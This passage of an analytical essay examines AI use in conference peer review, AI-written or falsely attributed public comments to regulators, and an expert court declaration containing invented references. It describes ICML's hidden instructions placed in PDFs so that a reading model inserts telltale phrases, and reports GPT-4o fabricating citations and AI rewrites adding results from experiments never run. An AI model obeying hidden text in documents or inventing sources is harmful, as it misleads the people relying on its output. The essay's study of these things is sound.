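ICLR responded the same week, saying it would desk-reject papers whose authors had used AI extensively without disclosing it. Reviewers who had posted very poor reviews, with false claims or invented references, could have their own papers rejected. Detectors would only help organisers decide what to check, and ICLR would act only on concrete evidence. It also promised to report on the rejected papers and irresponsible reviewers.

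In its final account the following March, ICLR (2026) reported 779 desk rejections among 19,525 submissions. That figure covers every kind of violation, including invented references, and ICLR did not report AI-related rejections separately. It therefore desk-rejected at most 4% of submissions for reasons connected with AI.

ICLR ran two detectors on its reviews and told area chairs, the researchers who oversee each paper's review, which ones both had flagged as entirely AI-generated. Area chairs could consider this when reporting poor reviews. Reviewers who were reported repeatedly would be removed from the reviewer pool, a mild penalty for those who didn't want to review. ICLR didn't say how many reviewers it sanctioned. Neither ICLR nor Pangram said how many of the flagged reviews included a disclosure, so the number of undisclosed ones is unknown.

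### Hidden phrases at ICML 2026

ICML adopted two policies on AI use in peer review because its reviewers were divided. *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2025) describes a survey of past reviewers, answered by only 74 people, in which about 40% strongly preferred a ban on AI and about 30% strongly preferred to be allowed to use it.

Under the no-AI policy, reviewers could not use a language model, except inadvertently through tools such as web search and grammar checkers. Under the limited policy, they could use one to understand the paper and polish their reviews, but not to assess the paper, suggest points or write the review. Authors could insist on the no-AI policy, and did so for 29% of main-track papers.

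To detect reviews written with a model, ICML then added text to each paper's PDF that a model would read but a person wouldn't see. The text instructed the model to include two phrases in its review. ICML drew these phrases at random for each paper from a list of 170,000. Software searched each review for its paper's two phrases, and a person checked every match in case the reviewer had noticed the hidden text and was pointing it out.

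Even if an innocent review happened to include five phrases from the list, the chance that both of the paper's phrases were among them would be less than one in a billion. ICML put the chance of even one false flag among its roughly 53,000 no-AI reviews at 1 in 10,000. This calculation doesn't depend on the reviewer's style, so people who write in a second language run no extra risk. The style detector that NeurIPS used to reject position papers comes with no such guarantee.

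Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, reported that ICML found AI use in 795 reviews by 506 people who had agreed not to use it. ICML deleted the reviews and removed 51 reviewers from the pool because more than half of their reviews contained phrases that revealed AI use. It also rejected 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions, because an author reviewing on the paper's behalf had broken the ban.

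The phrases show that a model read the paper and that some of the model's output ended up in the review, but not whether the reviewer or the model judged the paper. That distinction doesn't matter under a ban, but it does under the limited policy, where the same test matched about 2.9% of roughly 34,000 reviews. ICML took no action on those reviews because a reviewer could have uploaded the paper to understand it and then had the model polish her own review.

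The method also catches only careless reviewers. To be caught, a reviewer had to give the PDF to a model that followed the hidden instruction, then leave both phrases in the review. Most models followed it more than 80% of the time in ICML's tests. *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews* (2025), the research behind the method, found that over 94% of reviews with a hidden mark kept it after another model paraphrased them. But the trick was public for almost the whole review period, and a reviewer who knew about it could look for odd phrases and delete them.

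ICML caught roughly 5% of its no-AI reviewers breaking the ban on language models. In the anonymous survey by Kim and colleagues, which excluded the reviewers ICML had caught, 22.5% of no-AI reviewers admitted using a language model. Some may have asked a model to explain a theorem but written every word of the review themselves, which broke the ban but would leave no phrase from the model in the text. Among reviewers allowed limited use, 36.5% admitted at least one forbidden use. Reviewers often blamed their workload or said they were unsure where the limits were.

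### Should co-authors lose their paper?

ICML requires each submission to nominate one of its authors as a reviewer. If that author broke the ban, ICML rejected the paper however good it was, which penalized all the co-authors too.

This is harsher than arXiv's practice of holding co-authors jointly responsible for fabricated references. A co-author can check the references in her own paper but not a colleague's confidential reviews, and she may not even know which papers he was reviewing. Agarwal and colleagues also said they weren't judging the quality of the reviews they flagged, so several innocent people could have lost a publication over a thorough and accurate review.

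In ICML's defence, a paper's authors owe the conference honest reviewing in return for the reviews they receive, and they choose who will do it. Even a reviewer who would happily leave the reviewer pool cares about his own paper, so the penalty probably deters. But ICML could get much of the same effect by barring the offender from submitting for a few years, as some survey respondents suggested. Future co-authors could then decide whether to wait for him or publish without him.

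### A workshop on how neural networks work

AI safety researchers have the same problem in their own peer review. In *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*, Lee and Arcuschin Moreno give safety as one reason for mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks function. Their workshop at ICML 2026 drew 801 submissions, up from 320 seven months earlier and 143 in 2024. Even though the workshop's chairs are specialists, they often read an abstract three times without understanding what it claimed.

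The chairs ran the AI detector Pangram on every paper and review. It classified almost every review from 2024 as human-written. By 2026, half of reviews had at least one passage flagged as AI-written, and 17% had every passage flagged. Over 90% of the papers the chairs chose as spotlights had less than a quarter of their passages flagged, and heavily AI-written papers were much less likely to be accepted.

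The chairs found 24 heavily AI-written papers that had at least one clearly human review and one clearly AI-written review. The AI-written reviews gave these papers scores 1.38 points higher on average. The difference is large, but the sample is small. Reviewers also chose whether to use AI, and a reviewer who is too busy to read a paper closely may both use a model and give a generous score.

Before review, the chairs rejected 59 papers for incomprehensible abstracts or egregious fabricated citations. Software had picked out the candidates, but one of the chairs read each paper before rejecting it. The chairs later asked authors whose abstracts were heavily flagged for permission to publish those abstracts as examples, and nearly all refused.

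### Higher scores, mostly for weak papers

Larger studies also find that AI-assisted reviews are more generous. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025) summarises early work by Russo Latona and colleagues, who found that at least 15.8% of the ICLR reviews they studied were AI-assisted. The AI-assisted reviews scored papers about 0.14 points higher than human reviews of the same papers, and raised the chance of acceptance by an estimated 3.1%.

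*Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (Sharma, Joachims and Dean, 2026) analysed over 125,000 paper-review pairs from three conferences. The study used word frequencies to estimate how much of each review came from a model, and counted a review as AI-assisted if that share exceeded 15%. To allow for differences between papers, it compared reviews of the same paper at ICLR 2024 and 2025. On ICLR's ten-point scale, scores in AI-assisted reviews were 0.24 points higher than in other reviews for human-written papers, and 0.34 points higher for AI-assisted papers.

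Sharma and colleagues found that AI-assisted reviews were generous to weak papers in general, by 0.4 to 0.5 points, and hardly generous at all to strong ones. AI-assisted papers benefited more because they were more often weak. When they compared papers of similar quality, Sharma and colleagues found no significant favouritism within papers towards text written by models.

They also had GPT-4o review papers by itself, and it gave almost every paper a 6 or 7, whatever its quality. The AI-assisted reviews were much less generous, which suggests that people who used AI often lowered its scores or chose their own. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so newer models may do better.

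AI help with the area chair's summary and recommendation may matter more. Given the same reviewer scores, ICLR papers had about 24% higher odds of acceptance if the area chair's text was AI-assisted. That would raise a 50% chance of acceptance to about 55%. Yet when GPT-4o made the decisions alone, it accepted 19% of a sample in which area chairs had accepted 47%, so the area chairs evidently weren't just copying a model's verdict. Those who used AI may already have been more lenient.

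Averages also hide reviews that are unfairly harsh. *ICLR, LLM-Generated Reviews, and What the Data Shows* describes a promising paper whose authors withdrew it after two very negative reviews, both of which Pangram labelled entirely AI-generated.

### What changed when ICML assigned policies at random

Reviewers who choose to use AI may differ from those who don't, which weakens all of these comparisons. Kim and colleagues avoided this problem with an experiment at ICML 2026. They randomly chose 10% of the 16,877 papers whose authors had accepted the limited policy and moved them to no-AI reviewing.

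| Outcome | No-AI policy | Limited policy |
|---|---|---|
| Papers accepted | 27.0% | 26.5% |
| Average score (1 to 6) | 3.31 | 3.32 |
| Reviewers' confidence (1 to 5) | 3.57 | 3.55 |
| Average length of a review, in characters | 3,383 | 3,633 |
| Area chairs' rating of review quality (−2.5 to 2.5) | −0.05 | 0.03 |
| Reviews labelled human by Pangram, in a sample | 58.8% | 37.0% |

The limited policy made reviews about 7% longer and had almost no effect on scores or decisions. Area chairs rated the reviews slightly higher, but about half of that difference disappeared when Kim and colleagues adjusted for length. In a second comparison, they randomly assigned reviewers to the policies and examined 940 papers with reviews from both groups. Scores and quality ratings were practically identical.

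This is good evidence about the two policies but weaker evidence about AI itself, because so many reviewers ignored the ban. Kim and colleagues argue that noncompliance can't fully explain the result, since the policies did change how much reviewers used AI. But by Pangram's count, they changed it by only about 22 percentage points. If AI help raises a score by 0.14 points on ICML's scale, roughly equivalent to the quarter of a point that Sharma and colleagues found on ICLR's, the limited policy would raise the average by only about 0.03 points. That is smaller than the experiment's margin of error of about 0.04, so both studies could be right.

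### Missed errors and repeated points

A review can give a reasonable score and still miss what is wrong with a paper. Human reviewers set a low baseline for finding flaws. In an older experiment that Kim and colleagues mention, only one of 79 human reviews identified a flaw planted in a paper, while GPT-4 could find certain flaws.

Baumann and colleagues showed that AI reviewers can also reward fabrication. They had a model rewrite 60 ICLR papers in response to an AI review, without running any new experiments, and AI reviewers' scores rose by 0.45 points on average. They then examined five papers that had gained at least a point. One now reported accuracy figures from an experiment that was never run.

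They also used software to measure how much AI reviews repeat one another in content and language. At ICLR 2026, fully AI-generated reviews of different papers had an average similarity of 0.486, only slightly higher than the 0.467 for other reviews. The difference was larger in a simulation with GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose scores for the same papers had a correlation of 0.49, compared with 0.18 between pairs of human reviewers at ICLR.

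When two reviews from similar models agree, both may be right, but an area chair could mistake them for two independent opinions. If she knew where they came from, she could give them less weight.

Scores from fully AI-generated reviews also predicted ICLR's decisions less well. Among papers with both kinds of review, the average score from human or AI-assisted reviews ranked a random accepted paper above a random rejected one 82% of the time, compared with 71% for fully generated reviews. But averages are more reliable when they include more reviews, and the gap narrowed to 80% versus 75% among papers with at least two reviews of each kind. ICLR had also told area chairs which reviews its detectors had flagged. If the chairs discounted those reviews, the AI scores would predict decisions poorly even if the scores were accurate.

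### AI feedback that nobody hid

The best evidence that AI can improve peer review comes from trials in which everyone knew AI was being used. At ICLR 2025, Thakkar and colleagues ran a randomised trial on more than 20,000 reviews, in which a model commented on the reviews and the reviewers decided what to change. Of the reviewers who received comments, 27% revised their reviews. The revised reviews were about 80 words longer, and evaluators who didn't know which version they were reading found them more informative.

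AAAI, another large AI conference, went further and gave each of 22,977 papers an extra review written by AI, at a cost of less than a dollar per paper. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* that these reviews were clearly labelled, gave no score and replaced no human reviewer. The system checked each paper in stages, running code to test the mathematics and searching the web for related work, then criticised and revised its own review.

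In 5,834 survey responses, authors and committee members rated AI reviews above human ones on six of nine criteria. The biggest advantage was in identifying technical errors, at 0.67 points on a scale from −2 to 2. But respondents also thought AI reviews contained more technical errors and focused more on minor issues. Among committee members, 47% agreed that the AI review had identified problems a person would have had difficulty catching, and 49% agreed that it had missed points a person would probably have caught.

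These are opinions from volunteers who knew which reviews came from AI, not counts of real errors. The system was also much more elaborate than the chatbot a rushed reviewer might use, so its success does little to justify undisclosed AI reviews.

### Disclosure, a ban or indifference?

The evidence on leniency and repetition favours disclosure, because an area chair could correct for both if she knew how a reviewer had used AI. The AAAI trial also supports disclosure. But ICLR's rule gives no evidence that reviewers would disclose honestly.

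The evidence for a ban on AI writing help is weaker. ICML's ban barely affected decisions, and many reviewers broke it. In the earlier ICML surveys, about 40% of respondents said losing AI writing help would hamper them and they might stop reviewing. A ban may still be right for reasons these studies don't measure, such as confidentiality or because authors want a person to judge their work.

ICML's result is the best argument for indifference to undisclosed AI writing. But a conference can accept the wrong papers without its acceptance rate changing, and area chairs may give longer reviews higher quality ratings.

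A better experiment would count the errors that reviewers catch. Authors would volunteer papers and plant a serious mistake in each, and the organisers would mix them with ordinary papers for reviewers who had agreed to take part in such a test. The organisers would randomly assign reviewers to work either without AI or with a model provided by the conference, which would log how each reviewer used it. They would also decide at random whether area chairs saw a statement describing that use. They would need about 430 reviews of flawed papers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 10% in the share of reviews that catch the mistake, or more if several reviewers read the same paper.

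If reviewers with AI caught more mistakes, a ban would be hard to defend on grounds of quality. Disclosure would be worth requiring if area chairs then rejected more of the flawed papers when they saw disclosure statements, and indifference would look reasonable if the statements made no difference. There would be a better case for a ban if reviewers with AI caught fewer mistakes and the statements didn't help area chairs compensate.

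## AI-written submissions in public comment processes

A US agency that proposes a regulation usually has to take comments from anyone, and may know little about a commenter beyond the name on the form. As a result, a comment may be submitted under the name of someone who has never seen it. This problem is rare in peer review, because conference organisers choose their reviewers and can remove those who break the rules.

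### Mass, computer-generated and falsely attributed comments

The Administrative Conference of the United States distinguishes between computer-generated comments, whose substance comes from software, falsely attributed comments, and mass comments, though news stories often confuse the three. Mass comments arrive in unusually large numbers, typically because an organisation has asked its supporters to send the same text. *Mass, Computer-Generated, and Fraudulent Comments* (Balla et al.), the consultants' report behind the Conference's advice, gives the example of an agency that normally gets a few dozen comments and suddenly gets thousands.

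A comment can fit one of these descriptions or all three. If 10,000 nurses each agree to send the same letter about the 72-hour deadline, the letters are only mass comments. A man who writes one letter himself and signs it with the hospital manager's name has filed a falsely attributed comment without using AI. A lobbyist could produce comments that fit all three descriptions by having a model write 10,000 letters and signing them with names from a mailing list.

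The remedies also differ. Software can group duplicate comments, and an agency can look for false names by contacting the people named, but an AI detector does neither.

The Conference's 2021 recommendation is advice that agencies may ignore. In The Regulatory Review's *Improving the Management of Public Comments in a Digital Age* (2021), Conference attorney Danielle Schulkin writes that agencies should consider tools such as reCAPTCHA, a test meant to keep out bots, and software that groups repeated comments. They should also be open and consistent about how they treat all three kinds of comment, and tell the public which comments would help them most. Next TV's *FCC Gets Federal Direction on Handling Bogus, Mass Comments* adds that agencies should "welcome" a mass comment as one text with many signatures.

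Schulkin writes that everyone who worked on the recommendation agreed that it was wrong to use other people's names, but they disagreed about the rest. Some wanted to discourage mass campaigns because rulemaking isn't a plebiscite. Others thought that campaigns could reveal public values, or how well people would comply with a rule. Some thought bots could be useful for finding typos, broken links and wrong legal citations in a proposal. The Conference did not settle these disagreements, and advised agencies on managing comments of any origin.

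### Net neutrality in 2017

The best-known flood of false comments came five years before ChatGPT. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) was considering repealing its net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from favouring some traffic. It received more than 20 million comments, according to Richard Revesz, who later headed the White House office that reviews regulations.

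The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, says that bots sent more than a million comments from fake constituents who supported repeal. Regulators noticed only because hundreds of thousands of the comments were so similar. *Pro Democracy Groups and Leaders Urge Federal Agencies Not to Silence Public*, a statement from Free Press, which campaigned to keep the rules, cites the New York attorney general's finding that the broadband industry had secretly funded millions of comments.

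A current model could word each of those comments differently, which would remove the clue that exposed them. The names would be no more genuine, so an agency could still uncover the fraud by asking people whether they had written the comments.

### Twenty thousand emails about gas heaters

In June 2025 the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air quality for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles, voted 7–5 against two rules on gas heating. The rules would have set rising sales targets for electric heat pumps and put fees on gas furnaces and water heaters. The district had received more than 20,000 messages opposing them, whereas most items on its agenda attract fewer than ten comments.

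Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a reprint of a *Los Angeles Times* investigation, traced the messages to CiviClick, which sells software for advocacy campaigns and calls its platform "AI-powered". Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, had hired CiviClick. Klink is a partner in a lobbying firm whose clients include the owner of the Southern California Gas Company, which opposed the rules. He didn't answer questions about who paid for the campaign.

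Some of the emails looked odd. Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that one thanked the district's executive officer for opposing a rule his own agency had written. Several came from the same CiviClick address but appeared to be from different people. Staff contacted 172 of the people named on the comments. Of the five who replied, two confirmed that they had sent a message and three knew nothing about it.

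Three denials are enough to justify an investigation, but they don't show how many of the 20,000 messages were false. Even if the five people were a random sample of everyone named, the true share of false names could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%, at the 95% confidence level. The five may also not have been typical, since someone who finds that a stranger has used her name may be more likely to reply than someone who sent the email and forgot about it. Narrowing the margin of error to about ten percentage points would take about 100 replies. At the same response rate, the district would have to contact about 3,400 people to get that many, so phone calls would probably work better.

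AI's role in the campaign is also unclear. CiviClick's website offers AI help with writing messages, but the *Los Angeles Times* couldn't establish how the campaign had used it. The company's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, later denied to both the newspaper and Takemura that it had used such tools in this case. A Sierra Club campaigner told Takemura that he was "highly skeptical" of the denial. The district's staff found the emails' language and metadata suspect, but Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI* reports that they did not definitively conclude that AI had written the emails. Clevinger has an obvious interest in denying AI use, but CiviClick's advertising of AI tools is poor evidence that this campaign used them.

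It is also unknown whether the emails changed the result. People inside the agency told the *Los Angeles Times* that the emails almost certainly influenced the board. Klink said that the platform "made the ultimate difference", but he said it in a sponsored article. The board was under other pressure. Klink counted almost 40 local governments among the opponents, the US attorney in the region had threatened to take the district to court, and about 250 people joined the meeting to comment. Two changed votes would have reversed the outcome, so even a slight influence could have been decisive.

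Environmental groups asked the state attorney general and the Los Angeles district attorney to investigate. No formal investigation had begun by spring 2026, when Takemura was writing.

Retellings have exaggerated the incident. An analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 1159* (2026), quotes a coalition of local governments as saying that a consultant had used AI to generate the emails and that "many" of the people contacted had disowned them, but the district had heard from only three.

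### The Bay Area and North Carolina

Two similar cases provide better evidence of false names. In the San Francisco Bay Area, an industry association used a platform called Speak4 to email members of the regional air board. CleanTechnica's *Advocates Call for Investigation into AI Campaign that Used Residents’ Identities*, a Sierra Club press release, says that a watchdog group obtained 85 of the emails through a records request. The *San Francisco Chronicle* confirmed that the people named as senders of at least ten had not consented. In North Carolina, a campaign used CiviClick to send emails supporting a gas pipeline. Takemura reports that when two county commissioners replied, the supposed senders had no idea what the commissioners were talking about.

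| Place | Messages | Evidence of false names | Evidence of AI writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Southern California | More than 20,000 | Three denials among five replies | The platform offers AI tools; the company denies using them here |
| Bay Area | 85 obtained | At least ten confirmed | The platform advertises AI |
| North Carolina | Number not reported | People who denied writing to two commissioners | The platform offers AI tools |

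In all three places, the evidence that someone misused people's names is stronger than the evidence that AI wrote the messages. Requiring commenters to disclose AI use would have done little in any of these cases, because anyone willing to sign a stranger's name would presumably also lie about using AI.

### How common AI-written comments are

Outside these campaigns, researchers have tried to measure how many ordinary comments involve AI. The Technology Policy Institute's *AI Isn’t Flooding FCC Comments (At Least Not Yet)* describes a scan of comments in two FCC proceedings, one on moving telephone networks to internet technology and one on satellite licensing. Pangram, the detector that NeurIPS used, classified 131 of the 144 comments as fully human-written, two as fully AI-generated, and 11 as containing some AI text.

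The institute looked closely at one of those 11, from the satellite company Embratel TVSAT. Pangram split the filing into 17 overlapping passages. The first seven, which included the summary and the arguments about foreign ownership, scored below 5% for AI. Most of the later passages scored above 50%. The highest score, 79%, was for a list of five proposals for changing how companies report their satellites' positions.

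The institute's article concludes that the "substantive heart" of the filing was human and that AI helped with the routine parts. The scores don't support this. The filing's five specific proposals are the sort of content an agency has to consider, and they were in the passage that looked most like AI writing. Embratel's lawyers may have worked out all five and had a model tidy the list, or the model may have suggested some of them. Only the company's drafts could show which happened. Claude wrote the entire article from the researchers' prompts, as a note at the top discloses.

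*30% of Public Feedback on Higher Education Act Changes* (Lambert, 2026) found far more AI in comments to the US Department of Education about student aid. Lambert is a marketing director at Originality.ai, which sells the detector used in the study and benefits if people worry about AI text. The detector labelled 215 of 707 comments (30%) "likely AI". The study left out another 417 comments because they had fewer than 100 words. If none of those involved AI, the share among all the comments falls to 19%.

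The article doesn't report a test on comments from before ChatGPT, and the label may also cover comments that people wrote and then polished with AI. In the Arabic study, light AI polishing made the same company's detector misclassify most human-written articles.

Lambert also argues that AI comments clustered around the most important policy questions, because 84% of them contained words related to eligibility. But the article gives no comparable figure for human comments. The flagged comments were about a third longer, so they would contain more keywords of almost any kind.

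Both studies may be roughly right. Trade groups and companies filed most of the FCC comments, and they can pay lawyers to write. A student worried about her grant can't, so she has more reason to use a chatbot. Someone could test this explanation by running both detectors on both sets of comments and on comments the same agencies received before 2022. Neither study covers a proceeding about AI regulation, and no comparable count for such a proceeding or consultation is known.

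### An experiment on state legislators

The Brennan Center describes a 2020 field experiment that indirectly tested whether officials can recognize AI-written messages by reading them. Researchers sent about 35,000 emails on policy issues to more than 7,000 state legislators. People had written half of the emails, and GPT-3, then the leading language model, had written the rest. The researchers compared how often legislators replied to each kind, assuming they wouldn't answer an email they recognized as machine-written.

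On three of the six issues, the AI-written and human-written emails got replies at statistically indistinguishable rates. On the other three, the AI-written emails got fewer replies, but only by 2% on average. GPT-3, which wrote the AI emails, is primitive by current standards, so a current model would probably do at least as well.

A reply is weak evidence that anyone was fooled, because staff may answer every constituent out of courtesy, including those whose emails look generated. The experiment does suggest that offices weren't filtering out AI text, but it didn't measure whether the emails changed any legislator's view. The North Carolina commissioners discovered the false names only because they wrote back.

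### What Regulations.gov checks

Most federal agencies take comments through Regulations.gov, which uses reCAPTCHA. The Brennan Center explains that visitors tick a box to say they aren't robots while the software checks their behaviour for signs of automation. This makes it harder for a bot to file thousands of comments through the web form. However, reCAPTCHA doesn't check the commenter's name, and a person who passes the test can paste in any text. AI systems are also getting better at passing such tests, which can still be an obstacle for people with impaired vision.

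Agencies can sort comments after they arrive. Revesz reported that one agency used software to reduce 300,000 comments to 30,000 distinct ones. At one minute per comment, that cut reading time from 5,000 hours to 500. The reduction would have been smaller if the letters had been reworded, although newer tools may be able to group comments by their arguments.

### California's new law

California has passed a law on the subject, SB 1159, which Senator Christopher Cabaldon introduced in February 2026, the day after the *Los Angeles Times* published its investigation. LegiScan's *CA SB1159* (2026) records that it passed the Assembly 74–0 and won final approval in the Senate 37–0, and the governor signed it on 30 September. Like most California laws, it should take effect on 1 January.

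According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026), the California law doesn't count an AI system as a "person" or "member of the public" under the state's laws on rulemaking, open meetings, public records and environmental review. It also forbids anyone to knowingly use AI to give the false impression that a real person took part in a government process. The Governor of California's *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026) describes the law more narrowly, as requiring comments at local government meetings to come from "real people, not AI bots".

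An amendment in June protected people who use AI to take part themselves, including those who need assistive technology, as long as the "volume and frequency" of their participation are reasonably consistent with an ordinary person's. The law doesn't require them to tell the agency that they used AI, so the hospital manager could have a model expand or even generate a comment to a California agency without disclosing it.

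Two civil liberties groups opposed the bill. The First Amendment Coalition feared that an agency could declare someone an AI and then ignore her comment or records request. Oakland Privacy pointed out that people may speak at local meetings under an alias, and that officials who wanted to be sure a commenter was human would probably have to invade her privacy. The amendment addresses some of these concerns, but agencies still have no clear way to decide who is human. The law lets them use the verification tools that AI companies must provide under another California act, but the Assembly committee described those tools as covering images, audio and video, which wouldn't help with a written comment.

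The new ban on AI impersonation wouldn't cover CiviClick's campaign, the case that did most to publicise the problem, if CiviClick didn't use AI, however many of the names were false. Other laws might apply, since false attribution can breach several civil and criminal statutes, as Schulkin notes. California's earlier law on bots wouldn't have applied, because it deals with deception meant to sell something or influence an election.

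### A bill that turns on "substance"

The *Comment Integrity and Management Act* (2026), a bill Representative Clay Higgins introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require federal agencies to verify "to the greatest extent possible" that a human submitted each electronic comment. Agencies would have to label mass comments and could post one sample with the number of copies received. Each agency would also need a public policy on how it posts and considers computer-generated comments.

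The bill defines a computer-generated comment as one whose substance is "primarily generated by computer software", including AI, "rather than by a human being". This is narrower than Revesz's 2024 definition, which covered comments generated "in part or in full" by a computer tool. The Conference's 2021 definition also refers to substance but doesn't include the word "primarily".

| How the comment came about | Conference, 2021 | White House office, 2024 | House bill, 2026 |
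|---|---|---|---|
| A person wrote it and a model polished it | Not computer-generated | Probably computer-generated | Not computer-generated |
| A person dictated the content and a model wrote it up | Probably not | Computer-generated | Probably not |
| A model added points to a person's notes | Unclear | Computer-generated | Depends on who supplied most of the substance |
| A model supplied everything | Computer-generated | Computer-generated | Computer-generated |

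Suppose a patient of the hospital hears about the 72-hour rule and dictates a complaint to a chatbot. In March the hospital told her that her scan was clear. In May it phoned to say that the software had misread the scan, and nobody could explain the delay. If the model turns this into four paragraphs and adds nothing, her comment isn't computer-generated under the bill, because the substance is hers even though the model wrote every sentence.

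The model might also add that such delays are common, that hospitals should tell patients when they tell the agency, and that they should do so within 24 hours. She reads this, agrees and sends it. Software has now generated most of the substance if the agency counts points, because the model supplied three of the five. But the agency could have got those three from any chatbot, and only she could tell it about the two months. If the agency measures substance by what only she could provide, it is still mainly hers. The bill doesn't specify which measure to use, and the agency couldn't apply either without knowing what she had dictated.

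She would easily pass the bill's other test because she is a human who submitted a comment, and so would someone who pasted in a fully generated one. But a person who wrote every word herself might fail if she used an advocacy platform whose software submitted the comment for her.

Under the bill, each agency would set its own policy for handling computer-generated comments. The bill states that it does not affect how agencies consider mass comments, but it has no such clause for computer-generated ones. Agencies would still have a legal duty to consider relevant comments, and the Brennan Center thinks that only a highly accurate screening tool would be acceptable in federal rulemaking. Agencies would have one year to adopt their policies, but Congress's auditors would have two years to report on how to identify computer-generated comments, so the policies may be due before the report is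 available.

These details come from the bill as introduced and may have changed, because a staff memo, the House Oversight Committee's *Committee Business Meeting* (2026), said the chairman would offer a substitute text. The committee's *Markup Wrap Up* (2026) reports that members approved the bill on 22 July. The vote was 24–19, and Legis1 shows that every Republican who voted supported it and every Democrat who voted opposed it. As of August, LegiScan's *Comment Integrity and Management Act* (2026) listed no later action, so the bill still had to pass the House and the Senate.

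### Wider access and weaker signals

AI help could correct an old imbalance in rulemaking. According to the Brennan Center, regulators tend to discount comments about values and preferences in favour of a few detailed technical ones, which often come from industry. A patient who knows something the agency needs to hear may not know how to connect it to a reporting deadline, and a chatbot can show her how.

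Cabaldon told *Planning Magazine* that taking part in government has always involved some friction, and that officials could treat the trouble people took as a sign of how much they cared. He worries that officials will lose that sign if AI reduces the effort to nothing. That would be a real loss, but effort was never a very good measure. A retired engineer can spend an evening on a comment more easily than a nurse with two jobs, even if the nurse cares more. Form letters also let people comment with one click long before ChatGPT.

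Campaigns that use AI to reword one letter thousands of times mislead officials most when they count opinions, as an elected board may do even though comments aren't votes. An agency that wants to know how many people support a position would do better to count people than texts. It could do this with the Conference's idea of one comment with many signatures. Organisers would gain nothing by rewording the letter, and the agency could phone a random sample of the signers.

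For the same reason, "Did you agree to send this?" and "Did an organisation supply the text?" are more useful questions for a comment form than "Did you use AI?" Honest commenters could answer them easily, and a few phone calls could expose a campaign that answered falsely for other people. Agencies should keep such checks light. Dylan Plummer of the Sierra Club, who wants the CiviClick campaign investigated, told *Planning Magazine* that more guardrails could also discourage real people from commenting. Kelly Hickler, a planner quoted in the same article, suggests asking for something simple, such as a ZIP code.

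### When the agency uses AI to read

Agencies have also used AI for years to analyse thousands of comments at a time, according to Cary Coglianese, a professor of regulation quoted in Government Executive's *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions*. Contractors used to photocopy the comments, cut them up and sort the pieces by topic. California has used AI to gather the public's views on how AI is affecting work, according to *Planning Magazine*.

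Sorting comments by topic is fairly harmless if an official then reads them. The risk is greater if a model summarises them and no official reads the originals, because the model could leave out the patient's two-month delay and record only that some commenters favoured faster reporting. Jonathan Walter, of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, warned in the same *Government Executive* article that officials could also instruct a model to ignore every comment that mentions race or gender. He didn't claim that any agency had, but commenters would have trouble finding out if one did.

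Federal agencies must publish inventories of how they use AI, but these don't necessarily reveal how an agency used it in a particular rulemaking. Ascher argues in *Seeking Disclosure of AI Usage in Agency Rulemaking* that administrative law may already require more disclosure. Courts expect agencies to disclose the important facts and data behind a proposed rule, and to explain the assumptions in any computer model they rely on. These expectations may not cover some uses of AI, such as software that only sorts comments.

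Ascher's organisation, Governing for Impact, filed a comment on a proposed federal employment rule with 11 questions for the agency, including whether it had used AI, which prompts it had given, what the output was and how staff had checked it. Ascher thinks agencies probably have to give a reasoned response to comments that make a legal and policy case for disclosure. The hospital manager could add the same questions to her comment on the 72-hour deadline, whether or not she had used AI to write it.

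## AI in expert testimony and policy documents about AI

An agency that doubts the nine-day claim can phone the hospital manager. A court can check claims more thoroughly, because the other side's lawyers may question an expert under oath and are paid to look for mistakes in her report. Some of the best-documented cases of undisclosed AI co-writing therefore come from expert evidence, and the best known of them concerned a law about AI.

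### A declaration in defence of a deepfake law

In 2023 Minnesota restricted the spread of deepfakes, realistic AI-made imitations of real people, when the aim is to injure a political candidate or influence an election. Christopher Kohls and Mary Franson, a state legislator, sued, arguing that the law violated free speech. In October 2024 they asked a federal court for a preliminary injunction to stop the state from enforcing the law during the lawsuit. Keith Ellison, the state's attorney general, responded on 1 November with declarations from two academics, one of them Jeff Hancock, a Stanford communication professor and an authority on misinformation.

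Hancock cited a 2023 journal article as evidence that people struggle to recognise deepfakes even when they know deepfakes exist. Kohls and Franson's lawyers found that the journal was real, but the cited pages belonged to other articles, the permanent link led to an error message, and search engines found no such title. They asked the judge to exclude the declaration. The law professor Eugene Volokh then checked the other references and couldn't find a second article either, as he reported in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Apparent AI Hallucinations in AI Misinformation Expert's Court Filing Supporting Anti-AI-Misinformation Law*.

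Hancock gave his account on 27 November. According to The Stanford Daily's *Stanford misinformation expert admits to ChatGPT ‘hallucinations’ in court statement* (2024), he had written bullet points with the word "cite" in brackets wherever he meant to add a reference later. He then asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to turn them into a short paragraph, and it replaced the placeholders with invented references. GPT-4o also introduced an error into the author list of a real study.

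Hancock got the same kind of help as the hospital manager whose notes a model expanded. He told the court that he "wrote and reviewed the substance" of the declaration, while Minnesota Reformer's *Misinformation expert used AI to draft testimony containing misinformation about AI* (2024) reports that he used GPT-4o to draft much of it. Both could be true if his bullet points already contained the ideas. But Hancock said he couldn't remember exactly what he had typed into ChatGPT. The opposing lawyers pointed out that ChatGPT keeps logs, which would have served as a writing record, and asked for them to be preserved.

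Ellison asked to file a corrected version with real references, and Hancock said he stood by every claim. The opposing lawyers disputed this in the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Plaintiffs’ Response Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Keith Ellison’s Motion* (2024). The declaration claimed that people are more likely to believe deepfake videos than false text, and in the corrected version Hancock cited an editorial of his own to support this. In the passage the lawyers quote, however, he had written that people detect deception about equally well in text, audio and video, and that deepfakes had the "potential" to do more harm. The lawyers were arguing for their clients, but if they quoted him fairly, his new citation didn't fully support the claim.

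### Why the judge refused a correction

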